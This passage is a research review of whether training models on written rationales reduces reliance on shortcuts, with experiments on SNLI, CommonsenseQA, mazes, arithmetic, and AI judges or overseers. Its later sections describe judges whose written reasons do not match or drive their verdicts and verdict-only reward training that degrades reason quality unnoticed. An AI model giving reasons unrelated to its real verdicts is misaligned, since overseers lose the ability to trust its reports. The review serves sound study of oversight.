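Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, did not alter the training data. They trained over 700 models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on SNLI and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question set. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs for SNLI and from 1,000 to about 7,600 questions for CommonsenseQA. Each comparison covered five or ten random seeds, because reliance on shortcuts varies a lot between training runs. The models gave the label first, then the rationale.

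To measure reliance on shortcuts, Ross and colleagues looked for words that predict the label in the training data, as "sleeping" predicts contradiction. They then selected easy test examples, where such words suggest the right label, and hard ones, where they suggest a wrong one. A model that relies less on shortcuts should have a smaller accuracy gap between the two groups. For SNLI, they added two outside test sets. HANS contains sentence pairs whose surface form always suggests entailment, though only half are entailments. CAD contains sentences that people edited to change the label.

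With little data, rationales slightly helped the BART and GPT-2 models on SNLI. For BART-large trained on 1,000 pairs, accuracy on hard examples rose from 73.8% to 75.9%. With more data, rationales lowered accuracy on hard examples and widened the gap for all of these models except BART-large. Rationales affected the T5 models differently, hurting both on HANS at every training set size but narrowing the gap for T5-large with at least 5,000 examples. On CommonsenseQA, rationales generally helped the larger BART and GPT-2 models, but tended to hurt the smaller ones and both T5 models with the full training set. Many of the gains on hard questions were no larger than their standard errors.

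As in the GPT-3 experiments, larger models within a family usually gained more from rationales or lost less.

One possible reason for the gains is that any additional text to learn makes it harder for a model to overfit its labels. To test this, Ross and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each one accompanied the wrong pair of sentences. The table shows the change relative to training on labels alone, for BART-large and 1,000 pairs:

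| Measure | With the right rationales | With mismatched rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the SNLI test set | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Accuracy on hard examples | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Gap between easy and hard (lower is better) | −2.04 | +4.15 |
| Accuracy on CAD | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| Accuracy on HANS | +0.44 | +0.86 |

The content of the rationales mattered, since mismatched ones made the model worse on everything except HANS, where all three versions scored close to 50%, the level of guessing. Ludan and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-3, but swapped rationales only between examples with the same label. Under a planted cue, the swapped rationales still raised accuracy by 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the right ones. The results may differ because, under that restriction, a swapped rationale never supports the opposite label.

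The type of rationale also mattered. For CommonsenseQA, annotators wrote positive rationales, which explain why the right answer is right, and negative ones, which explain why the other options are wrong. With 1,000 examples, positive rationales raised BART-large's test accuracy by 2.2 points, negative ones lowered it by 4.1, and a blend of both lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer rationales to the length of the positive ones did not eliminate the drop in accuracy. GPT-2-medium, however, improved with all three types.

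This result is awkward for judges, because the best reason for preferring one response is often a fault in the other. The rationale for the water notices, for example, has to mention that A runs to 120 words. But a negative rationale in CommonsenseQA describes four rejected options, often in dictionary style, and Ross and colleagues suspect the problem is that these descriptions have little to do with the right answer. A single decisive fault in the losing response is much more relevant to the verdict.

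### What could reconcile the two experiments

The experiments differ in at least four ways: whether the rationale comes before or after the label, model size, the amount of data, and whether the shortcut was planted or natural.

For the order, we can write out the training loss for an input x with label v and rationale r:

Label first: −ln P(v | x) − ln P(r | x, v)

Rationale first: −ln P(r | x) − ln P(v | x, r)

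When the label comes before the rationale, the label's part of the loss is the same as in training on labels alone. The rationale can affect the label only indirectly, through the weights that produce both. When the rationale comes first, the model can use it to choose the label instead of relying on a cue. In *e-SNLI*, a classifier given only the human explanation recovered the label 96.8% of the time. A model trained on such rationales and a planted cue has two excellent predictors of the label, but only the rationale still predicts it once the cue no longer matches.

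Training a model to reason before it labels can also introduce errors, because a bad rationale can produce a bad label. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, examined 100 cases in which a model trained to reason first was wrong and a model trained on labels was right. The rationale was illogical or irrelevant in 75 cases and only restated the problem in 23. In the other 2, the answer contradicted the rationale.

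Neither Ludan's nor Ross's experiment varied whether the rationale came before or after the label. Camburu and colleagues did, but they measured accuracy and the quality of explanations rather than reliance on shortcuts. When the explanation came first, label accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.6%, and the share of correct explanations rose from 35% to 50%. The two later experiments can be roughly compared because both trained BART-base on 1,000 examples derived from SNLI. Training with rationales lowered its accuracy by nearly 40 points in Ludan's experiment, where the rationale came first, and barely changed it in Ross's, where the label came first. But Ross and colleagues also kept a copy of every example without a rationale in the training data, which probably protected their model's accuracy.

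Both experiments tested the effect of model size and found the same trend, but the sizes they tested hardly overlap. In Ludan's experiment, rationales helped most in models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, and even the smaller of these is more than 16 times the size of the largest model in Ross's. Size could therefore account for much of the disagreement.

More examples made rationales more useful against a planted cue but less useful against natural shortcuts, plausibly because natural shortcuts have exceptions and larger datasets contain more of them. If a natural shortcut fails in 10% of cases, 1,000 examples contain 100 exceptions and 100,000 examples contain 10,000, so labels alone increasingly correct the model's reliance on it. A planted cue that always matches the label has no exceptions in a dataset of any size, so the labels provide no evidence against it.

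Ludan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by weakening the planted cue. They used e-SNLI and the cue based on clusters of similar texts, with these results for GPT-3:

| Correlation of cue and label in training | Share of examples where they agree | 1,000 examples: labels only | 1,000 examples: with rationales | 4,000 examples: labels only | 4,000 examples: with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
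| 0.2 | 60% | 91.4% | 86.8% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 85.8% | 82.8% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% | 91.0% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61.4% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 87.6% |

The second column follows from the first if the cue and both labels are equally common. Rationales helped only when the cue was right in about 90% of the examples or more. The length rule in the worked example is right 90% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured weaker imbalances in real preference data, and the one for lists amounts to a correlation of about 0.3. At that strength, the model trained on labels alone was more accurate in this experiment than the one trained with rationales.

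This result comes from one task, one cue and one model, and single figures are noisy. Elsewhere, the paper reports 70.6% and 89.2% for the same setting with a perfect cue, instead of 61.4% and 79.8%, although the gap between the two formats is nearly identical. Still, shortcut strength is the only one of the four differences that either experiment varied and found to reproduce both outcomes, with rationales helping against strong shortcuts and lowering accuracy against weak ones.

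### Newer models and judges

Several recent studies bear on this question, though most did not plant a shortcut cue. The study whose task is closest to a judge's is *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025), which trained Mistral 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three other language models supplied the training ratings and rationales. For each of six collections of conversations, the team trained one version on 10,000 ratings alone and another on the same ratings with rationales.

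A rater that has learned the quirks of one collection should do badly on others, so testing across collections is an indirect test for shortcuts. Six collections give 30 ways to train a rater on one and test it on another. Rationales reduced the error in rating naturalness in 27 of them. In one case, the error fell by more than half when a rater trained on film dialogue was tested on questions about Amazon products.

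This evidence about shortcuts has an important gap, because the test ratings came from the same three models as the training ratings. If those models favored long answers, a rater that learned the same bias would score well on every test that used their ratings. Results on a further 500 conversations, on which two human experts had agreed, are somewhat reassuring. Rationales reduced the error there for all six raters, although in one case only from 0.0151 to 0.0148. Random words taken from the rationales also helped, so part of the benefit had little to do with the reasons given.

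Rationales can still reduce accuracy in newer models. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks with 20,000 examples each, with the rationale before the answer. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Rationales helped most on the tasks that were hardest for the model. The harm persisted on the tasks the team retested with a larger model and with rationales from stronger models. This suggests that rationales are more likely to help an overseer check a proof than sort posts by tone.

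Rationales that do not support the answer can even create a shortcut. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that small models trained on such rationales learn to link the question directly to the answer. To counter this, they train the model to answer from correct rationales and to revise incorrect ones.

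Researchers still plant cues in training data to test whether models rely on shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO and a related method when 10% or 90% of the training data contains a planted cue. Models often, but not always, did worse when more of the data contained the cue, and no method was best in every case. The same design would work for a judge. Researchers would plant a cue in its training comparisons, train one copy on verdicts alone and another on verdicts with rationales, then test both with the cue removed.

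Other studies ask a model for reasons without training it on any. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with eight worked examples in the prompt, mainly on datasets designed so that shortcuts fail. Adding human-written rationales to the examples raised average accuracy for two models and lowered it for three. Rationales written by ChatGPT, after it was shown a few human ones, raised it for all five, by 3 to 7 points. As in the training experiments, rationales did not have to be written by humans to help, and their effect depended on the model that used them.

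Reasoning before the verdict sometimes strengthens a judge's position bias, a preference that depends on the order of the texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges comparing two texts had fewer extreme cases of this bias when they gave their verdict without reasoning first. When they ranked a longer list, however, a method with intermediate reasoning had the least position bias.

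*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which five judges compared two summaries from the same language model. One was labelled as the work of a language model and the other, falsely, as the work of traditional machine learning, so any preference had to come from the labels. With an ordinary prompt, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the verdict that the labels favoured. A prompt that made the judges reason first increased the shift in all five, to as much as 71%. These judges had no training on rationales for the task, so the result does not contradict Ludan's. But it shows that writing reasons before a verdict is not enough by itself to make a model ignore a shortcut.

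## Which part of a rationale does the teaching

A model that becomes more accurate after training on rationales has not necessarily learned to reason the way the rationales do. If written reasons improve an overseer that compares notices like the two about the water, the improvement has at least four possible explanations.

The overseer may have learned a procedure of counting the words, finding the limit and comparing the two numbers. It may instead have learned only which features are relevant, because "limit", "100" and "120" keep appearing in the rationales. The benefit may also come from extra computation. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so writing any text before the verdict increases the processing it does before deciding. Or the rationales may only regularise training, because having more text to predict makes it harder for the model to overfit the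 verdicts.

These explanations predict different results when researchers tamper with the rationales in the training data. The table shows what should happen to the gain from rationales if each explanation were the only one at work:

| Explanation | Rationale moved after the label | Words scrambled | Words masked | Rationale swapped with another input's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Disappears | Disappears | Shrinks quickly | Disappears |
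| Relevant features | Remains | Remains | Remains until the key words are gone | Disappears |
| Computation | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Regularisation | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Scrambling a rationale destroys its argument but keeps its information. A scrambled rationale for the water notices still attaches "limit", "100" and "120" to the right pair of responses. Swapping replaces the rationale with a fluent one about something else, perhaps a poem, which keeps the form of an argument but removes the information about the notices.

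### Moved, scrambled and masked rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, ran most of these tests on three small language models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters. They gave a larger model, Mistral-7B, three sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions with the correct answers, and it wrote a rationale for each question. They then trained the small models on the answers and rationales.

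One of them, Gemma-2B, scored 68.5% on CommonsenseQA after training on labels alone. Guessing would score 20%. With rationales, its accuracy was:

| Position of the rationale | Intact | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 70.6% | 25.8% |
| After the label | 72.6% | 71.1% |

All three models did better on all three question sets when the rationale came after the label, and they gained between 4 and 16 points over labels alone. A model trained this way answers before it would write any reasons, so neither a written procedure nor extra computation can explain the gain. Scrambling the words in these rationales lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average, so their order hardly mattered.

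There is a simpler reading of the collapse to 25.8% than the procedure explanation. A model trained on scrambled text before the label has to write its own scrambled text at test time and then answer based on it. On QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, Gemma-2B scored 20.5% under this treatment, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The result shows that writing nonsense before an answer does harm, but it doesn't show that sensible text helps by teaching steps.

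Wadhwa and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replaced a random share of the words in each rationale with a mask symbol. Masking up to about a fifth of the words made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the label. When the rationale came before the label, accuracy fell rapidly beyond 40% masking, and at 60% the models did worse than with labels alone. When it came after the label, some benefit remained until more than 60% of the words were masked, and then accuracy levelled off at what labels alone achieved. This is what we would expect if a limited number of words provide the benefit and random masking eventually removes them.

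The team tested the computation explanation directly by training GPT-2 with a fixed run of meaningless filler tokens before the label. The filler helped, sometimes a lot, but its benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens, later declined, and never matched that of real rationales.

In the most informative test, the team kept only the 15 tokens in each rationale that most influenced the label, out of an average of 36.3. They estimated influence with integrated gradients, which moves from a neutral input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly each token affects the output along the way. These tokens worked about as well as the full rationales when placed after the label, even in random order. Words that human annotators picked as necessary for the answer helped less. For Gemma-2B on QuaRel, accuracy was 73.4% with labels alone, 74.8% with the annotators' words, 78.2% with full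 rationales and 79.0% with the 15 influential tokens. The words people consider necessary apparently differ somewhat from those that are useful to models, which matters for anyone who asks annotators to highlight the decisive part of a response.

When the team replaced each rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer, accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of training on labels alone. This is evidence against regularisation, but it isn't decisive, because a model can predict such words from the label and ignore the question. Ross and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used ordinary rationales and changed only which input each was paired with. This mismatch lowered accuracy on most measures.

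The relevant-features explanation fits these common-sense questions best. The rationale connects words in the question to the answer, and training on it changes how the model processes the question. Readings of GPT-2's internal layers support this explanation. On questions that every version answered correctly, the version trained with rationales after the label usually settled on the answer about a dozen layers earlier than the version trained on labels alone.

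Common-sense questions, however, rarely need a long chain of steps. A bodybuilder throws a baseball faster than a nerd because of greater strength, and a model that has connected "bodybuilder" to "strength" has little left to work out. The idea that rationales teach a procedure would be better tested on tasks that require one.

### Swapped search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a reasoning trace, a record of the steps the A* search algorithm took to find it. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check whether a trace is valid for its maze.

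The team also made a swapped dataset, in which every maze had its own correct path but the search trace of a different maze. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples, and later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model, on 50,000 examples with the traces in plain English. The table gives the share of correct paths. All the models trained on one type of maze without loops, and the last two types are new to them:

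| Model | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| From scratch | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same type | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

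For the models trained from scratch, traces for the wrong maze were about as useful as correct ones, and much more useful when the training mazes had loops. The model trained on wrong-maze traces found a correct path in 89.1% of new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. A repeat with different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%. The models trained on wrong-maze traces never wrote a valid trace.

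Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not change this. It raised the accuracy of the swapped model in the first row from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model still wrote no valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

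These results contradict both the procedure and the relevant-features explanations, because a trace for another maze contains neither the right steps nor the right walls. They do not distinguish between the computation and regularisation explanations, since the trace always came before the path and the team did not test meaningless filler. Swapped traces may have an advantage partly because they are easier to write. A correct trace has to follow one maze for thousands of tokens, whereas a swapped one only has to look like a search. Across the five types of test maze, about 36% of the traces from the first correct-trace model were malformed, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart.

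Consistency also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, accuracy fell when the team swapped only some of the traces and recovered when it swapped all of them. A mixture gives a model no stable relation between trace and path to learn.

The pre-trained model, Qwen3-8B, behaved differently. Training on swapped traces did slightly worse than training on paths alone, while correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the model's results as largely consistent with the others, because swapped traces raised its score far above the 1.3% it had before any training on mazes. Paths alone did this too, so the fairer comparison is between the last three columns. Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes in pre-training, as the team notes. A model that starts with random weights may learn from any trace what coordinates are and which cells are neighbours,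 which a pre-trained model has less need to learn. Most overseers start from pre-trained models, so the lower half of the table is more relevant to them.

### Where swapped traces fail

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues repeated the swap with grade-school mathematics (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026). A generator writes word problems in which some quantities depend on others, such as the number of organs in all the manatees of a salt marsh, and a valid trace computes one quantity per sentence. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The team trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because the arithmetic is modulo 23 and any product with a zero factor is zero.

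| Operations | Valid traces | First 30% of sentences scrambled | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 95.4% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

At every level of difficulty, the model trained on swapped traces did no better than a model that wrote no trace. On problems with up to 15 operations, it got 82% right, compared with 88% for the model without traces. The 82% resembles the result for mazes, but most of these problems were short. Swapping traces only between problems with the same number of operations didn't help either, so writing a trace of the right length was not enough.

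Light scrambling reduced accuracy less than swapping did. With the first 10% of sentences scrambled into a single block, the model matched the one trained on valid traces at every level. With 30% scrambled, it was still three times as accurate as the no-trace model on problems with 15 operations. The scrambled block still contained the right names and values, and the sentences after it were readable. On long problems, heavy scrambling reduced accuracy more than swapping did. Accuracy at 15 operations fell to 0.6% with 75% of sentences scrambled and to 4.8% with all of them scrambled. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar collapse with scrambled text before the label.

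Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mathematics and mazes differ in how much serial computation they require, meaning steps that each depend on the result of the one before. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can chain only a limited number of steps before it has to write down an intermediate result. Problems with four or five operations fit within that limit. For longer problems, the model needs its earlier results in the text, and a trace from another problem contains the wrong results. New types of maze change the grid's layout but not its size, so they don't necessarily require a longer chain of steps.

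The supply of training data may also have contributed. The mathematics models saw newly generated problems throughout training, more than 50 million in total, so there was little risk of overfitting and regularisation could bring little benefit. The maze models trained on the same 500,000 mazes several times.

A solution with a wrong final answer can still teach a model if most of its steps are sound. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained models on a stronger model's solutions, some of which ended in a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 23% after training on solutions with right answers, 19% after training on solutions with wrong answers and 17% after training on correct solutions written by humans. The wrong answers often followed mostly sound steps. Of ten such solutions that the team read, six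 had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. When the stronger model deliberately wrote solutions that were wrong throughout, the Gemma model's accuracy fell to 8%, below the 12% it scored without fine-tuning. On a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations to reach a target number, though, solutions with right answers were about twice as useful as those with wrong ones.

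The human solutions were at a disadvantage because their wording was less familiar to the model, which none of the four explanations covers. After the stronger model paraphrased them, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter model. An experiment that compares human reasons with model-written ones therefore also compares their writing styles.

### How many examples a trace can save

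The experiments measure accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, ask instead how many examples a learner needs, and how far traces can reduce that number. Their learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, each of which produces a trace and an answer for any input. One of them, h*, is the right rule. The learner picks any rule that fits all its examples, and we want to be confident that the chosen rule gives a wrong answer on at most a share ε of new inputs. If the examples contain traces, the following number is enough:

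m = ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) ) / I(ε)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted probability of failure. I(ε) is the "CoT information", where CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace:

I(ε) = minimum of −ln P( h and h* give the same trace and the same answer )

The minimum is over every rule h with an error rate above ε, so its value comes from whichever of these rules is hardest to tell from the right one.

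By the definition of I(ε), a bad rule fits a single random example with probability at most e^(−I), and fits m independent examples with probability at most e^(−mI). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−mI). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. The same argument holds for answers alone, with ε in place of I(ε). Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, correct traces never increase the number of examples needed.

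In one of the paper's simulations, a rule multiplies each of the last eight digits of a string of zeros and ones by a weight of −1, 0 or 1, then appends a 1 if the sum is at least zero and a 0 otherwise. It does this 16 times. The trace is all 16 new digits, and the answer is the last one. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. The wrong rule closest to the right one gives a different answer on about 5% of inputs, while I is about 0.32, so every wrong rule produces a different trace from the right one on at least 27% of inputs. For a 5% chance of failure, the numerator is 8.79 + 3.00 = 11.79, so the learner needs about 236 examples with answers alone and 37 with traces. In the simulation, traces reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold, close to the predicted sixfold.

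In another simulation, the trace listed every state a simple machine passed through while reading a string, and the predicted saving was about 600-fold. But a trace that varies independently of the answer saves nothing.

We can apply the same measure to the length rule on 1,000 pairs. The length rule and the content check give the same verdict on 90% of pairs, so a verdict alone gives −ln 0.9 = 0.105 of information for telling them apart. If half of the rationales name the decisive fault in the content, which the length rule would never do, and the other half are too vague to distinguish the rules, then the two agree on both verdict and rationale in only 45% of pairs. The information rises to −ln 0.45 = 0.80, nearly eight times as much.

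This assumes that a model which judges by length also writes about length. If the candidates include a rule that picks the shorter response but writes about the word limit, its rationales match the correct ones, and only its verdicts can distinguish it from the correct rule. The information falls back to 0.105, so the rationales add nothing. How much an overseer can learn from reasons therefore depends on how closely the model ties its verdicts to its reasons.

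The formula also assumes that some rule in H reproduces every trace and every answer, so the traces must be correct. Altabaa and colleagues show that if some rule gets all the answers right but no rule reproduces any of the traces, a learner that tries to fit both has no guarantee and would do better to discard the traces. Swapped traces are close to this case, since nothing in a problem determines which other problem's trace accompanies it. The theory therefore guarantees no benefit from them, which fits the mathematics results. It cannot explain why they helped in mazes, because it covers only the number of examples, not how a network searches for a rule or how much it can compute before answering.

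### What carries over to overseers

Apart from the theory, everything above concerns models that solve problems. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, report one of the few comparisons on evaluation tasks. They started from human ratings of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. They had a reasoning model write up to 16 traces for each item and kept the first that reached the human rating. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the ratings, with or without these traces.

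Agreement with people was measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.197 before training, 0.191 after training on ratings alone and 0.281 after training with traces. On one task, rating how engaging a story is, traces reduced agreement from 0.275 to 0.048.

The average gain is substantial, but its cause is unclear. The starting model already reasoned before answering, and training on bare ratings taught it to stop. The version trained with traces therefore did more computation before its verdict and also had better information about what to look for. Zhang and colleagues did not move, scramble or swap the traces, so any of the four explanations could account for the result.

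If an overseer gives better verdicts after training on reasons, that is only weak evidence that it judges by those reasons. In Wadhwa's experiments, the largest gains came from training on reasons that the model would write only after answering, if at all. An overseer could learn that word limits matter from the rationales it is trained on, and so become more accurate, even if the reasons it writes play no part in its verdicts. Finding out whether they do requires causal tests on the trained model.

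How much a rationale's content matters probably depends on what the overseer has to check. Judging tone may require only a few relevant features, so scrambled or abbreviated reasons could teach it almost as well as full ones. Checking a proof or following an agent through a long task takes many steps that depend on one another, and the mathematics results suggest that for these tasks the written steps have to be about the specific case being checked.

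Training a model on correct rationales does not guarantee that it will give sound reasons later. Puduppully and colleagues found that their model trained only on valid traces almost always wrote valid ones for problems of familiar length. On longer problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and in about half of these traces a reader could find the errors only by comparing the trace with the problem. If overseers behave similarly, their reasons will be least reliable on work harder than anything in their training data, which is also where people are least able to check them.

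These results don't show that it is safe to train a judge on careless reasons. The experiments scored only answers, but a person who relies on an overseer also reads what it writes. They also tested on ordinary questions or harder problems of the same kind, not on data where a shortcut stops working. Researchers could identify which part of a rationale protects a judge from shortcuts by adding three more copies of the judge to the planted-cue test suggested earlier. One would be trained with the rationales after the verdict, one with their words scrambled, and one with rationales from other comparisons that have the same verdict.

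## Judges that write reasons, rewarded for the verdict alone or for the reasons too

In most of the experiments on rationales described so far, models learned to imitate reasons written by a person or another model. A judge trained by reinforcement learning writes its own reasons, and training shapes them only through the reward. What happens to the reasons if the reward depends only on the verdict?

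### From scores to written reasons

Until 2024, most trained models that checked solutions to maths problems were classifiers. A language model read a problem and a solution and returned a single number r between 0 and 1. The loss was −ln r for a correct solution and −ln(1 − r) for an incorrect one. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) first had the model answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This worked about as well as the classifier or slightly better. They then trained the model to write out a check of the solution before answering. At test time, it wrote 32 checks of each solution, and the score was the average of the 32 probabilities of "Yes".

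The written checks helped catch mistakes that are easy to miss. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off if bought as a bundle. The solution left out the "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. The classifier scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015. A 9-billion-parameter verifier of this kind, trained only on grade-school problems, also transferred well to competition mathematics, where using it to select among another model's solutions raised the share of problems solved from 28% to 44.6%.

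Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks for training data and kept those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak because a guess passes it half the time. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, which made errors easier to find and produced better verifiers. But they still filtered only on the verdict, so a check that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning could enter the training data.

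Many later judges learned instead by reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict. A comparison of two responses has only two outcomes, so a right verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a right answer in mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that models rarely reached right answers to maths problems by invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, however, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with reasons that did not match those humans gave, as did 44% of the right verdicts from one specialised 7-billion-parameter judge.

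### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues built a reward that depends on the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. They had GPT-5 split the justifications written by HelpSteer3 annotators into reasons that each make a single point. GPT-5 also merged duplicates, dropped vague remarks and kept only points that identify a problem.

For the advertisements with a "count limit 100" mentioned earlier, the checklist has four points. Three are faults in the rejected response, which uses hashtags, breaks the limit and never names the product. The fourth is a fault in the chosen response, which leaves out the idea of playing the game in advance. The team's test set has 1,000 pairs from four domains, with three to seven points per pair and an average of 4.4.

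The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model then scores how fully each human point appears in the list, from 0 to 1. A complaint that does not locate the problem scores 0. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human point, so a single broad reason cannot earn credit for several. Among all the pairings that satisfy this rule, the method uses the one with the highest total score. The metric, called rationale consistency, is

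RC = average over all pairs of ( total matching score / number of human points )

During testing, the judge may list at most five reasons. In the advertisements case, o3 covered three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini scored 0. The best of 19 recent models scored only about 0.4 over the whole test set.

It made little difference whether a Qwen model or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching, as their scores were almost perfectly correlated. The matching therefore looks reliable, but the human lists may still be missing good reasons.

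### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

For training, Wang and colleagues scored each list of reasons by its average precision (AP), which gives more credit when matching reasons come early:

AP = (1/n) · Σ (share of the first k reasons that match), summed over each position k that holds a match

Here n is the number of human points. Suppose the checklist for the two water notices has two points: A runs over the word limit, and A repeats the hours. A judge lists the limit first, B's friendly tone second and the repetition third. The first and third reasons match the checklist, so AP = (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the judge swaps the first two, AP falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

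An unmatched reason at the end of the list carries no penalty, and the team did not limit the number of reasons during training, so a judge could keep adding guesses after its best ones.

The full reward is AP if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the notices. Two pick B and have an AP of 0.83, four pick B but only praise its tone, and two pick A. The table shows the score GRPO gives each judgment. The middle column adds AP to a reward of 1 for a right verdict, similar to how some other methods reward agreement with human critiques.

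| Judgment | Number | Verdict only | Verdict plus AP | Verdict times AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks B, with matching reasons | 2 | +0.58 | +1.35 | +1.73 |
| Picks B, only praises its tone | 4 | +0.58 | +0.06 | −0.58 |
| Picks A | 2 | −1.73 | −1.48 | −0.58 |

The verdict-only reward makes praise for B's tone more probable at the same rate as the observation about the word limit. The product reduces the probability of that praise by as much as it reduces the probability of a wrong verdict.

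The judge also learns from different groups of judgments under the two rewards. If all eight verdicts are right, a verdict-only reward gives every judgment the same value, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The product can still separate good reasons from bad ones. But if none of the eight judgments matches a human point, the product is 0 for all of them, and the judge learns nothing even if half the verdicts are wrong.

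### How the reasons changed in training

Wang and colleagues trained two judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3. Each judge had a verdict-only version and a version with the combined reward, and everything else in the training was the same. They tested verdict accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code:

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
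|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gains on JudgeBench are large, at 9.1 and 6.3 points, but uneven. For the 30B judge, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2% on code and did not change on maths. The results also don't establish why accuracy rose, because a human checklist gives the judge information about what to look for in each pair that the verdict-only version never received.

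The effect on the reasons themselves was clearer. This table gives rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 test set and on a second set of 207 creative-writing pairs, which other annotators had labelled:

| Test set | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |

Verdict-only training made the judge's reasons agree less with human reasons on both sets. During training, both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who tracked only that reward would not have noticed the problem.

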